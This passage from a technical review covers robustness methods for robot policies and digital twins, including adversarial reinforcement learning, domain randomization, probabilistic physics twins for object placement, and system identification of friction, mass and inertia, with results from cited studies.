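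1. The program freezes the adversary. The protagonist attempts the task many times while the adversary pushes it, and the program adjusts the protagonist to raise its total reward.
2. The program freezes the protagonist and adjusts the adversary to lower that reward.
3. The program returns to step 1 and continues until both policies settle.

Engineers set the maximum force the adversary can apply. If it is zero, this is ordinary training. If it is too great, the robot never succeeds and has little to learn from. Between these extremes, the adversary keeps finding the current policy's weak points. Against a one-legged hopper, for example, it learned to push backwards while the robot was in the air and upwards while the foot was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

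Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task at standard values of mass and friction, then tested them at other values. Adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward than ordinary ones. Adversarial training also did little harm to performance under standard conditions. The best walker scored 5,854 with adversarial training and 5,418 with ordinary training, while the best hopper scored 3,590 and 3,614, respectively. The experiments did not include domain randomization.

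### Can a push stand in for a wrong mass?

The adversary in these experiments applied forces to the robot but never changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction. Pinto and colleagues argued that forces were enough, because errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the floor in the twin, an adversary can reproduce the difference by pushing against the robot's motion at the point of contact.

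Newton's second law gives the size of the push. Suppose a robot lifts a load with an upward acceleration *a*, and the real load is heavier than the twin assumes by Δ*m*. To make the twin's load move like the real one, the adversary has to add the force

$$w=-\Delta m\,(g+a),$$

where the minus sign means downwards. For one extra kilogram, this is 9.8 newtons when the load is still and 14.8 when it accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared. An adversary with a limit of 10 newtons can therefore imitate the extra kilogram in a slow lift but not in a fast one.

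If the adversary's push is slightly too weak, it may not reproduce any of the effect of lower friction. On the 25° slope described earlier, a block stays put at the twin's friction coefficient of 0.60 but slides at the true value of 0.42. If the block weighs 10 kilograms, the adversary needs about 12 newtons to dislodge it in the twin, and 16 to make it slide as the real one does. At 10 newtons the block does not move, so the robot never practises with a sliding block.

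Protection also depends on where the adversary can act. A push through an object's centre of mass produces no torque about that centre, so it cannot imitate a change in the object's moment of inertia. Other adversaries act only through the robot's motors. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) let the adversary add up to 0.25 to motor commands that otherwise ranged from −1 to 1. If a joint's motor can produce 40 newton-metres, this adversary controls 10. That is enough to imitate an unexpected load of 2 kilograms held still half a metre from the joint, but not 3 kilograms. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary cannot represent large changes in mass or friction.

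Even an adversary that could imitate a heavier load may not do so, because it is trained to find the most harmful push. In theory this doesn't matter, because a robot that can withstand the worst possible 15-newton push at every moment can also withstand an extra load that never pulls on the same point with more than 15 newtons. In practice, training produces one particular adversary, which is not guaranteed to be the worst possible one.

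### One adversary leaves gaps

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that walks east while the adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to push back against it and may lose its balance when the wind drops or comes from the south. A wind that changes direction at random from moment to moment is no better, because it cancels out on average. The robot needs practice with strong, steady winds from both sides, which a single adversary of the usual kind cannot provide.

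Vinitsky and colleagues found that policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very poorly against adversaries from other training runs. They then trained each policy against several adversaries, picking one at random for each attempt. With three adversaries, the policies also held up against adversaries from other runs.

They also tested whether this helped with physical changes. One test varied mass and friction over the same range that the domain randomization policy had trained on. Another raised the friction of some parts of the robot's body and lowered that of others. The table shows the average rewards over ten training runs.

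| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Half-cheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Hopper, uneven friction | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, uneven friction | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
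| Ant, uneven friction | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

When mass and friction varied, training against a single adversary made almost no difference or slightly worsened performance. Training against several adversaries helped the hopper a great deal and the other robots a little. On the hopper, results improved up to three adversaries and then tended to decline, perhaps because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary got less of it.

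Domain randomization did best on the hopper and the ant but worst on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, where the policy had specialized in the lowest friction values at the expense of the others. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the best method on the half-cheetah too. These results are older, but they suggest that a group of adversaries is most useful when engineers do not know which ranges to randomize.

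### Adversaries that push too hard

If the adversary learns faster than the protagonist, the robot spends most of its training falling over. *Taming the Adversary* deals with this by making large pushes expensive. The adversary no longer maximizes the robot's total cost (the opposite of reward), but the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\big]},$$

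where $c_{k+1}$ is the cost that follows step *k* and $w_k$ is the push at that step. Doubling every push quadruples the bottom of the fraction, so it benefits the adversary only if the robot's cost more than quadruples.

The paper tests this method on a simulated cart that balances two poles joined end to end. During training, the adversary pushed the upper pole sideways and the masses stayed fixed. The tests removed the adversary and halved or doubled the mass of each pole. The new method had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations, even though the other methods included domain randomization over the same range of masses. The exception was a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, where the new method's cost was 6.17 and the lowest cost among the other methods was 1.65.

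This result may not show that practice with pushes prepares a robot for wrong masses, for two reasons. With the correct masses, the new method's cost was already about a thirteenth of domain randomization's, so much of its lead may come from balancing better in general. A policy trained with random pushes rather than an adversary's had an average cost of 1.28 across the mass tests, compared with 0.89 for the new method, but costs varied so much among the 20 training runs that this difference could be chance. The difference was much clearer under a constant sideways push of 2 units, where the costs were 2.54 and 0.62. Training against an adversary evidently helped more than random pushes when the robot was pushed, but the experiment does not show that it helped more when the masses were wrong.

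Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, take a different approach, which they call RACER. Their adversary eases off when the robot is already in trouble, because a robot that is about to fall learns little from another push. They define a risk *R*(*s*), which for a walker grows as its torso sinks, tilts or moves too fast, and give the adversary the reward

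$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\big(r+R(s)\big),$$

where *r* is the robot's own reward. The adversary therefore loses reward whenever the robot is in a risky state. When Wu and colleagues reversed the rule, so that the adversary attacked harder in those states, training became much less stable. RACER also keeps two separate estimates of future reward from drifting apart, since pushes tend to make them disagree.

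RACER was tested on four simulated robots, first by varying physical properties such as mass, friction and joint damping, and then by training a new adversary against each finished policy. It did best in both tests. Against the new adversary, RACER's walker scored 299.9, compared with 257.7 for the method of Pinto and colleagues. Its hopper's lead, 190.1 to 153.4, is much less certain because the standard deviations over five training runs were 191 and 112. RACER was not compared with domain randomization.

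### Keeping the adversary plausible

Policies can also become overcautious if the adversary is allowed to do things that rarely happen. Two recent methods limit how far it can depart from what is likely.

Kim and Sreenath call theirs robust adversarial policy optimization, or RAPO. Besides training more often on the simulators that cause the most trouble, it changes how the program values each action. No second program pushes the robot. Instead, bad outcomes count for more than their probability *p* would justify:

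$$\tilde p(s')\;\propto\; p(s')\,e^{-\eta V(s')},$$

where *V*(*s′*) is the expected return from the next state. If two next states are equally likely and worth 10 and 0, their average is 5. With η = 0.1, the bad one gets 73% of the weight and the average falls to 2.7. A neural network learns a suitable η for each situation, subject to a limit on how far the new probabilities may stray from the old ones.

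Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor that had to guide a load on a cable along a curved path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kilograms and cables of up to half a metre. The harder test doubled both maximums and the range of random disturbances. The table gives the typical distance between the load and its intended path, counting only flights that did not crash.

| Training | Error in familiar conditions | Error in harder test | Crashes in harder test |
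|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Worst-scoring simulations only | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Single adversary | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO was almost as accurate as ordinary training in familiar conditions and far more accurate in the harder test. Domain randomization beat the single adversary in both. The errors leave out crashes, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they are, so the real differences are probably larger than the measured ones. However, the crash rates come from only 20 episodes, so crashes may not be rare even for a method that had none.

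RAPO is an extension of domain randomization, since it also trains on simulators with different physical parameters. On a simulated walker, Kim and Sreenath varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from half to one and a half times their normal values. RAPO did worse outside its training range when they removed either the extra weight on bad outcomes or the preference for difficult simulators, and worst when they removed both.

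*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) trains a policy on difficult experiences generated by a diffusion model. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic record of a whole attempt at the task remains. At each step, the program also nudges the record towards a lower reward. The aim is to improve the mean reward of the worst fraction α of attempts, and the method limits the nudges so that no attempt becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before (ten times for α = 0.1).

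All the real experience in training came from one setting of mass, friction and gravity. When Foffano and colleagues changed these values, their method did consistently better than both domain randomization and a method that trains against the worst parameter values. It also did not reduce performance under the training conditions. There, their hopper scored 3,280, compared with 2,999 for ordinary training, 2,316 for domain randomization and 362 for the worst-case method. Domain randomization scored lower than ordinary training, so it may have been a weak baseline in this experiment.

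The new method also performed worse when the physics changed drastically. Foffano and colleagues suspect that their model generates only attempts that are plausible under the training physics. This would explain why their policies are not overcautious but handle extreme changes poorly.

### Different tests favour different methods

A method that does well under changed physics may do badly under applied forces, and vice versa. *Taming the Adversary* also tested a cart with a single pole, which is easier to balance. The table shows the cost (lower is better) with the correct masses, under a constant sideways push, and at the worst combination of pole and cart masses.

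| Training | Correct masses | Constant push | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Single adversary | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Training with random masses worked best when the masses were wrong and worst against a push. Training against the single adversary worked best against a push but slightly worse than ordinary training when the masses were wrong. Training with random pushes, which had worked well with two poles, doubled the cost at the worst masses. Training for one kind of disturbance can therefore make a robot handle another kind worse.

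The exact ranking is uncertain because costs varied greatly between training runs. The push was also constant and did not respond to the policy, so the test compares two kinds of disturbance rather than a natural change with an attack. At 6 units, the push was more than twice as strong as anything the adversary could apply in training.

An older experiment, in *MICRO* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), did include attacks. MICRO and an earlier method, RAMBO, both learn from a fixed set of recordings and a model of the dynamics fitted to them. RAMBO trains the model to act as the adversary. MICRO fits several models and, when generating imagined experience, plans for the worst next state they predict. In tests on three simulated robots, MICRO performed much better than RAMBO when friction and gravity changed.

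Liu and colleagues then falsified the robot's readings of its own state in three ways. MICRO did better on the walker when the errors were random, and when an attacker chose them to change the policy's action as much as possible. RAMBO did better when an attacker used large errors to provoke the action with the lowest estimated value. Testing only changes in physics would not have revealed this weakness in MICRO.

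### From attacks to chance, and back

Adversarial training protects well against random disturbances that enter the robot in the same way as the adversary's. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, showed this with a robotic claw that had to turn an object through at least 180 degrees. They disturbed its joint commands either at random or with a trained adversary, up to the same maximum size. When that maximum was half the largest normal command, the success rates over 50 attempts were:

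| Training | Random disturbance | Adversarial disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 2% |
| Adversarial | 98% | 86% |

The adversary harmed performance far more than random noise of the same size, and training against it helped with both. Only the protection against random noise extended well beyond the level used in training. When Jian and colleagues doubled the maximum disturbance, the adversarially trained claw still succeeded in 92% of attempts under random noise, compared with 38% for the ordinary one. Against the adversary, the adversarially trained claw succeeded in only 2%.

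Results from a second, simulated task suggest that adversarial training has a small drawback. One robot arm had to pick up a block while another got in its way, sometimes by pushing the block off the table. Adversarial training raised the success rate against this opponent from about 30% to 50%. But when the other arm moved at random, the adversarially trained robot did slightly worse than the ordinarily trained one.

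Training with random variation protects a robot against an adversary much less well than adversarial training protects it against physical changes. In the 2025 experiment described earlier, the humanoid trained with random disturbances failed every time against an adversary. Domain randomization did help in the experiments by Zouitine and colleagues, but their attacker could change only physical parameters, and only slowly.

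Training against pushes protects a robot from changes in friction and mass only if the pushes have similar effects, are strong enough to reproduce the error, and vary enough that the robot cannot learn a single countermove. Even then it may fail, as the single pole example shows. A more direct approach is to let the adversary change the friction and mass. The rate-limited training of Zouitine and colleagues works this way, and it did better than domain randomization on average. But the engineer then has to decide which parameters may vary and by how much, as with domain randomization, and the main convenience of an adversary that only pushes is that it avoids this decision.

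## Should a twin hold a range of values for each physical property?

A twin that holds a range of friction values can show that an action might fail even if it would succeed at the most likely value. This helps when the friction is uncertain and the outcome depends on it. For other failures, such as an object tipping over because it landed slightly off target, a simple safety margin can work better.

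The training methods described so far use a range of values to produce a policy before the robot starts work. A probabilistic twin uses the range each time the robot chooses an action. It stores a probability distribution over θ, simulates each candidate action several times with values drawn from that distribution, and selects the action with the best average result. As Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, define it, the expected cost of action *a* in the observed scene *s* is

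$$U(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid s)}\big[\Phi(s,a,\theta)\big]\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Phi\big(s,a,\theta^{(m)}\big),$$

where Φ is the cost of the simulated outcome and *M* is the number of draws. If Φ is 1 when an object falls and 0 when it stays put, *U* is the probability of a fall. A conventional twin is the special case in which every draw is the same. Like domain randomization, this rule optimizes the mean and not the worst case.

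Suppose a robot has to put a cube on a 29° ramp. The cube stays put if the friction coefficient is at least 0.55, the tangent of 29°. A twin that assumes 0.60 predicts that the placement is safe. A probabilistic twin might draw four values, 0.66, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.58, and run a simulation with each. The cube slides only in the second simulation, so the estimated risk is 25%. If the cube stays put in all four simulations at a flatter spot nearby, the robot can put it there instead.

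### An experiment with seesaws and ramps

Hu and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated robot arm in four scenarios. In two, the arm placed a cube or a cylinder on the overhanging part of a plate, which could tip like a seesaw. In the third, it placed a cube on a ramp that became steeper partway down, where the cube could slide. In the fourth, it stacked one cube on another. A placement failed if any object moved more than 30 millimetres or turned more than 20 degrees within three seconds of release, unless the same thing happened in a simulation without the placement.

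Every method rated the same set of spots around the requested one, and the arm used the nearest of the spots rated safest. The probabilistic twin drew four sets of values for mass, friction, restitution and damping. The point-estimate twin differed only in using the average values. Predictions came from one simulator and actual outcomes from another, so the twin's contact physics was never exactly right, as it would not be with real objects.

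The table shows how often placements failed in 360 tipping trials and 179 sliding trials per method. The two shape-based methods ignore friction and only check whether the objects balance.

| How the arm chose the spot | Tipping | Sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested spot, no correction | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Shape only | 25.0% | 32.9% |
| Shape, allowing for landing error | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| Physics, point estimate | 25.8% | 16.2% |
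| Physics, four draws | 18.3% | 11.7% |

Sampling reduced the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points on tipping and 4.5 on sliding. On tipping, only the point-estimate twin failed in 30 trials, and only the probabilistic twin failed in 3. On sliding, the counts were 8 and 0, so that result depends on very few trials. Both results kept the same direction when Hu and colleagues scored the outcomes with other simulators.

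Further tests, which simulated dropping the objects without the arm, showed that the benefit came from having degrees of risk. When the researchers reduced the probabilistic twin's predictions to "safe" or "unsafe", it did no better than the point-estimate twin. A spot with a 25% risk was then rated the same as one with no risk, and the nearer of the two was chosen.

Four draws are also so few that a failure with a 25% chance on each draw would be missed about 32% of the time, compared with 1% for 16 draws. In the drop tests, tipping failures fell from 36.2% with four draws to 25.7% with eight and 15.3% with 16. Sliding failures were already down to 2.2% with four draws and fell only to 1.0% with 16.

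Sampling helped more when the assumed friction was too high. With an assumed average coefficient of 0.60, its advantage on sliding grew to 18.9 points when the true coefficient was 0.42 and shrank to 2.6 points when the true coefficient was 0.78.

The ramp's geometry probably explains the larger gain. Its lower face was at 26°, 29° or 32°, and a cube with a friction coefficient of 0.42 slides at all three angles. The point-estimate twin predicts a slide only at 32°. If the 16% spread that Hu and colleagues assumed for each object's friction is a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of four draws predicts a slide is about 68% at 29° and 18% at 26°. The arm can then move the cube to the 15° upper face, where any coefficient above 0.27 is enough to stop it sliding. The twin almost never draws a coefficient as low as 0.42, but a draw of 0.52 is low enough to predict a slide at 29°.

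### Margin problems and knowledge problems

The study's most useful finding is that tipping and sliding need different remedies. Hu and colleagues call tipping a margin problem and sliding a knowledge problem. Checking only whether the shapes balanced still left 25% of tipping trials failing. Hu and colleagues then averaged this check over landing errors of about 4 millimetres and 2 degrees, which rated spots near the tipping point as risky, and 1 trial in 360 failed. Averaging had no effect on sliding on the ramp, because an object's friction can't be worked out from its shape.

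The seesaw shows why a margin works. Suppose the plate and the cube weigh the same, and the plate's centre of mass is 10 millimetres inside the edge it pivots on. The plate tips if the cube's centre is more than 10 millimetres outside that edge. If the cube is 25% heavier than the twin assumes, the limit falls to 8 millimetres. This has the same effect as the cube landing 2 millimetres too far out, so a robot that aims 5 millimetres inside the expected limit can tolerate either error.

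Moving a cube 5 millimetres along an evenly sloping ramp does not make it less likely to slide, because the new spot is just as steep. Engineers could instead leave a margin in friction, for example by using only slopes on which the cube would stay put at a coefficient of 0.42. But to choose that figure, they have to know how low the friction might be.

In the drop tests, averaging over a margin larger than the real landing error did no measurable harm, and averaging over 2 millimetres prevented tipping even when there was no landing error. Averaging over less than the real error raised failures by 9 to 11 percentage points. Without landing error, a point-estimate twin that also rejected every spot within 10 millimetres of a predicted collapse had no tipping failures, compared with 36.2% for the probabilistic twin.

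Extra uncertainty in the twin can also provide a safety margin. When the probabilistic twin sampled each object's centre of mass as well, tipping failures fell from 40.5% to 16.8%. Most of this improvement remained when the objects' true centres of mass were held fixed, so it came largely from the twin choosing spots more cautiously.

The two remedies are easy to combine. Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilistic twin's risk map over the landing error without running more simulations. In drop tests with a 4-millimetre landing error, tipping failures fell from 38.5% to 0.5%. The sliding failure rate was 2.9%, about 6 percentage points lower than for a point-estimate twin with the same margin, and no stacks failed.

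Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) make a similar distinction for grasping in *graspit-py*, a software package for simulating robot hands. An error in the hand's position can move or remove its points of contact, while an error in friction changes the loads those contacts can support. Their program therefore closes the simulated hand again for each position error, but only recalculates the forces for each friction value.

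### Margins and ranges under attack

Hu and colleagues did not test attacks, but their distinction suggests how well each remedy would work against them. A margin protects against any small displacement, whatever its cause. If a robot has a 10-millimetre margin and its landing error never exceeds 4 millimetres, an attacker who falsifies the camera's position readings has to shift them by more than 6 millimetres to make the object tip. The margin should therefore cover the sum of the largest natural error and the largest displacement that the threat model allows, because an attacker would always push in the worst direction.

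Sampling friction from a range protects against tampering only as far as the range extends. Suppose a saboteur oils the 15° face of the ramp and lowers its coefficient to 0.15. The cube will slide, because it needs a coefficient of at least 0.27 to stay in place. But 0.27 is almost five standard deviations below the twin's average of 0.60, so the twin will practically never draw a value low enough for the cube to slide, and its estimated risk will be zero. For the twin to be reliable on every slope, its range has to contain the true friction.

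Even within the range, a few random draws can miss a danger that an attacker would find. If a spot is unsafe at 5% of the friction values in the range, four draws will miss the problem 81% of the time. For a simple slope, engineers can avoid this by also simulating the lowest friction they consider possible.

### Where the range comes from

The choice of range can matter more than the decision to use one. In *FIRMGrasp*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) rated 1,599 simulated grasps that all held firmly at a friction coefficient of 0.7. They evaluated each grasp at the average of the worst tenth of friction values in an assumed distribution. A narrow distribution, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, gave almost the same ranking as 0.7 alone. When they instead assumed that half of all surfaces had coefficients between 0.1 and 0.3, 53% of the grasps no longer held. The share that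 failed was 5% for a sphere and 86% for a mustard bottle.

Hu and colleagues set the ranges by hand for their main experiments. Their live system uses a vision-language model to estimate each property from an image, and sets the width of the range from the model's stated confidence. Such estimates can be poor. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a model's estimates of mass from images were off by about 150 grams on average, and adding the robot's torque readings did not significantly improve them.

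The stated confidence may be an even bigger problem. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models for ranges that should contain the right answer 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that ranges meant to be 99% reliable contained the answer 65% of the time. These tests covered population statistics and rough numerical estimates, not friction, and used older models. If the same is true of friction, a twin built this way will often have too narrow a range.

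Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Phys2Real* that the spread of a model's repeated answers could be a poor measure of its uncertainty, because the model could be "confidently wrong". Both studies of overconfidence widened the ranges until they contained the right answer often enough on questions with known answers. A robotics team could do the same with objects whose mass and friction it had measured.

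Guessed values are sometimes good enough. *SIMPACT* (2025) describes a system that builds simulations with mass and friction values guessed by a vision-language model. Its simulated and real outcomes agreed 89% of the time, although some tasks may not have depended much on the exact values.

### Costs and missing pieces

Hu and colleagues have not yet shown that their twin helps a physical robot choose better actions. They tested the system with eight people, who completed 19 of 24 stacking tasks with its guidance and 17 of 24 without it, a difference too small to show a benefit.

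Computing time limits the number of draws. A final check of seven spots with three draws each takes about half a second. A full risk map takes about 4.4 minutes, so the system builds it gradually in the background and concentrates on the area where the user is working.

The twin also does not learn from outcomes. If a cube slides, the twin still uses the same friction distribution for its next prediction. Hu and colleagues give a formula for updating the distribution but have not implemented it.

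Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020), in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*, built an earlier probabilistic twin, of a drone's wings, that did update itself. They first narrowed its distributions for properties such as stiffness by loading and releasing a real wing. In a simulated flight, the twin then used readings from 24 strain gauges, which measure how much a surface stretches, to estimate how much stiffness two damaged regions had lost. The drone made fast, steep turns until the estimated loss in the first region reached 60%, then changed to gentler ones. The change came within two time steps of when the true damage made it necessary. The estimate for the second region remained uncertain, but this hardly mattered because that region had little effect on the wing's strength.

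This twin selected between two kinds of turn as damage progressed, whereas Hu and colleagues' twin has to predict whether an object will slip or tip at one spot. Updating a twin is less useful if the first mistake ends the task.

*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that both averages over uncertain values and updates them. It solved all 25 runs across five simulated tasks, compared with 21 for a version that relied on single estimates. A difference of four runs could be chance, but the failures in one task illustrate the risk of relying on single estimates. The robot had to release balloons tied to a box until the box floated at a set height. It could not undo a release, and a balloon that hit the ceiling burst. The full system solved this task in all five runs, and the version with single estimates solved it in three. In one of the failed runs, that version acted on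 a simulation that predicted only 15 millimetres of clearance below the ceiling, even though earlier predictions had been off by more than that.

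## How can a twin learn the true values and keep up when they change?

A twin can learn a robot's friction and mass from measurements of force and motion, as long as the robot moves in ways that allow the effects of each to be told apart. To keep up when these values change, the twin must continually compare its predictions with what the robot does and revise the values when the two differ. This works for changes that last long enough to measure, but it cannot prevent the first mistake after a sudden change.

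### Fitting a joint

System identification means estimating physical parameters from measured motion and force. A simple model of a robot joint has three of them:

$$\tau = I\ddot q + b\,\dot q + \tau_C\,\mathrm{sgn}(\dot q).$$

Here τ is the motor's torque, $\dot q$ the joint's speed and $\ddot q$ its acceleration. *I* is the inertia and *b* the coefficient of viscous friction, also called viscous damping. Coulomb friction, $\tau_C$, has the same size at every speed and opposes the motion, so sgn sets its sign, which is 1 in one direction and −1 in the other.

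Suppose the true values are *I* = 2, *b* = 3 and $\tau_C$ = 4, in units of newton-metres, radians and seconds. Three movements would then need these torques:

| Motion | Speed | Acceleration | Inertia | Viscous | Coulomb | Total torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, steady | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Fast, steady | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Slow, accelerating hard | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 4 | 24.3 |

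The engineer measures only the speed, the acceleration and the total torque. In slow, steady motion, almost all of the torque goes into overcoming Coulomb friction, so the total shows roughly how large that friction is. Hard acceleration adds 20 newton-metres at the same speed, which gives an inertia of 2. The two steady motions differ by 5.7 newton-metres in torque and 1.9 in speed, which gives a damping of 3.

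If the joint only turns at 1 radian per second, the total resistance is always 7. Coulomb friction of 4 and damping of 3 would explain that, but so would 7 and 0, or 1 and 6. Repeating the motion does not help, and neither does reversing it, because both terms change sign together. Turning the joint at 2 radians per second would distinguish the three explanations, because the totals would be 10, 7 and 13 respectively.

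Real measurements are noisy, so engineers record many and choose the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors:

$$\min_{I,\,b,\,\tau_C}\;\sum_i\big(\tau_i-I\ddot q_i-b\,\dot q_i-\tau_C\,\mathrm{sgn}(\dot q_i)\big)^2.$$

This is the method of least squares. The unknowns only multiply measured quantities, so a computer can solve the problem directly, without a starting guess.

A whole arm also has to hold up its own weight. *Integrated Identification of Collaborative Robots for Robot Assisted 3D Printing Processes* (2026) describes a procedure that estimates masses and centres of mass from the torques measured while the arm holds still, and friction from slow movements. Friction reverses when the arm changes direction but gravity does not, so moving slowly through the same pose in both directions separates the two.

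### When a good fit is wrong

A parameter is identifiable if the data can distinguish its true value from other values. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, measure this by the fraction of the information about a parameter that remains once the others are also unknown. For the damping of the joint above, at steady speeds, the fraction works out as

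$$1-\frac{(\text{mean speed})^2}{\text{mean of speed}^2}.$$

This is zero if the joint moves at a single speed, and 0.45 if the joint spends half its time at 0.1 radians per second and half at 2.

Shin and colleagues fitted a simulated system with two unknown parameters to two recordings, one made with a sustained push and one with a push that alternated between strong and weak. Both fits matched their recordings almost down to the noise, but only the fit to the alternating push found the right parameters and predicted new motion well. A close match to the calibration data is therefore weak evidence that a twin's values are correct.

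The method searches for commands that make each parameter's effect stand out during at least one part of the motion. On a simulated four-legged robot with 50 unknown parameters, the average error was 7.3% of each parameter's search range with these commands and 11.2% with ordinary walking commands. Policies retrained with the estimates fell in 0.7% of trials when the estimates came from the designed commands and 2.6% when they came from ordinary walking. A policy trained on the uncorrected simulator fell in 22.4%, so ordinary walking provided most of the benefit. On a real humanoid, the designed motion reduced prediction error by 14.4% and ordinary motion by 11.9%, but control has improved little so far.

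Friction is often the hardest value to estimate. *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients* (2026) fitted twins to ten throttle valves, and some friction estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. This was partly because the valves differed and partly because the data could not fully separate friction from the spring's preload. Friction with a floor is also hard to estimate because its limit can be measured only when something slips. If a block stays at rest on a 20° slope, the coefficient of friction is at least 0.36, but it could be 0.4 or 0.9.

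### Doors, drawers and soil

A door's appearance may not show that it has a strong closer, or a drawer's that it is full. *ForceTwin* (Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2026) measures such objects with a handheld gripper that records its position and the force it applies. A person grips the handle and moves the part slowly to reveal Coulomb friction, at many speeds to reveal viscous damping, and with sharp accelerations to reveal inertia. The person also follows passively while the mechanism moves the part. The program uses the path to determine whether the part slides or turns, and about which axis, then fits the joint equation by least squares. The force readings are essential because a door with twice the inertia, friction and closing torque would swing in exactly the same way.

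On four objects with known mass or inertia, the average error was 29.5%, compared with 53.0% for estimates by a vision-language model. Estimates for the two heaviest parts were within 14%, but those for the lightest two were off by 30% and 64%, because light parts take so little force to move that sensor noise matters more. The language model's worst error, 83.5%, was for a heavy drawer whose contents were hidden from view. Engelbracht and colleagues had no independent measurement of friction, so they let two real doors swing shut and timed them. The twin's closing times were off by 16.3% on average, compared with 57.7% for times based on the language model's values.

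They then had two robots, a Franka arm and a four-legged Spot with an arm, open doors, drawers and an oven. The controller added the twin's predicted force to its usual correction for position errors. Averaged over nine pairings of robot and object, the robots completed 87% of the intended movement with measured values, 60% with the language model's values and 57% with no force prediction. The difference came from the stiff mechanisms. Spot opened the oven fully with measured values but moved its door only 4% of the way with the language model's values. The robots opened the drawers slightly further with the language model's values, but followed the intended motion less closely. The comparison used one fixed controller, and a stiffer one might have narrowed the gap.

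Karanfil, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Calibrated Physics-Based Digital Twin for Construction Vehicles*, calibrated the soil parameters in a wheel loader's digital twin. They replaced the three hinge pins of the real loader's bucket with pins that measure force, then adjusted the twin's soil parameters by trial and error to match the measurements. The error in the maximum force on the bucket fell from 118% to 5%, and the average error from 74% to 10%. The friction coefficient barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.68, while the soil's stiffness rose twentyfold and its rolling resistance tripled. With the same soil values and the bucket in other positions, the error in the maximum force was between 3% and 14%. This supports using the calibrated twin to predict force, but trial and error does not rule out other combinations of soil values that would fit as well.

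Both calibrations describe the object on the day of the measurements. Someone can empty the drawer, and rain can soften the soil.

### Monitoring and re-estimation

To notice such changes, the twin needs to monitor the residual, the difference between its prediction and the measurement. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, do this for a model gantry crane about half a metre high, which carries a small container from side to side:

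1. The program simulates each run that the crane performs and condenses the residual into an error score.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm.
3. It searches for parameter values that make the simulation match the recorded run.
4. It checks the score again. If no values bring it below the threshold, the equations no longer describe the crane, and the engineers need a different model.

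Mertens and Denil set each threshold at the largest score in ten normal runs. If normal runs vary independently, the next run's score has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the threshold, so this rule probably produces a fair number of false alarms. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss smaller changes.

To imitate worn bearings, researchers raised the top speed in a crane's digital twin by 2% to 20% and left the crane itself unchanged. Whether the program raised an alarm depended on which measure it used. The root-mean-square error revealed differences of at least 5% when calculated for the cart's speed, 10% for its position and 15% for the container's swing. Some other measures hardly responded, although all of them had worked in an earlier simulation of a different fault.

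The program then re-estimated the top speed from each of 50 runs. The crane's true top speed was 0.282 metres per second. When the search started from the twin's wrong value, the estimates averaged 0.294, about 4% too high, although the paper gives the excess as 2.4%. When it started from 90% of that value, the estimates averaged 0.279, about 1% too low, and varied less than half as much. The twin's speeds were about 10% too high on average, so the second starting value was already close to the true one. An engineer who did not know whether the twin's value was too high or too low could not have chosen the starting value so well.

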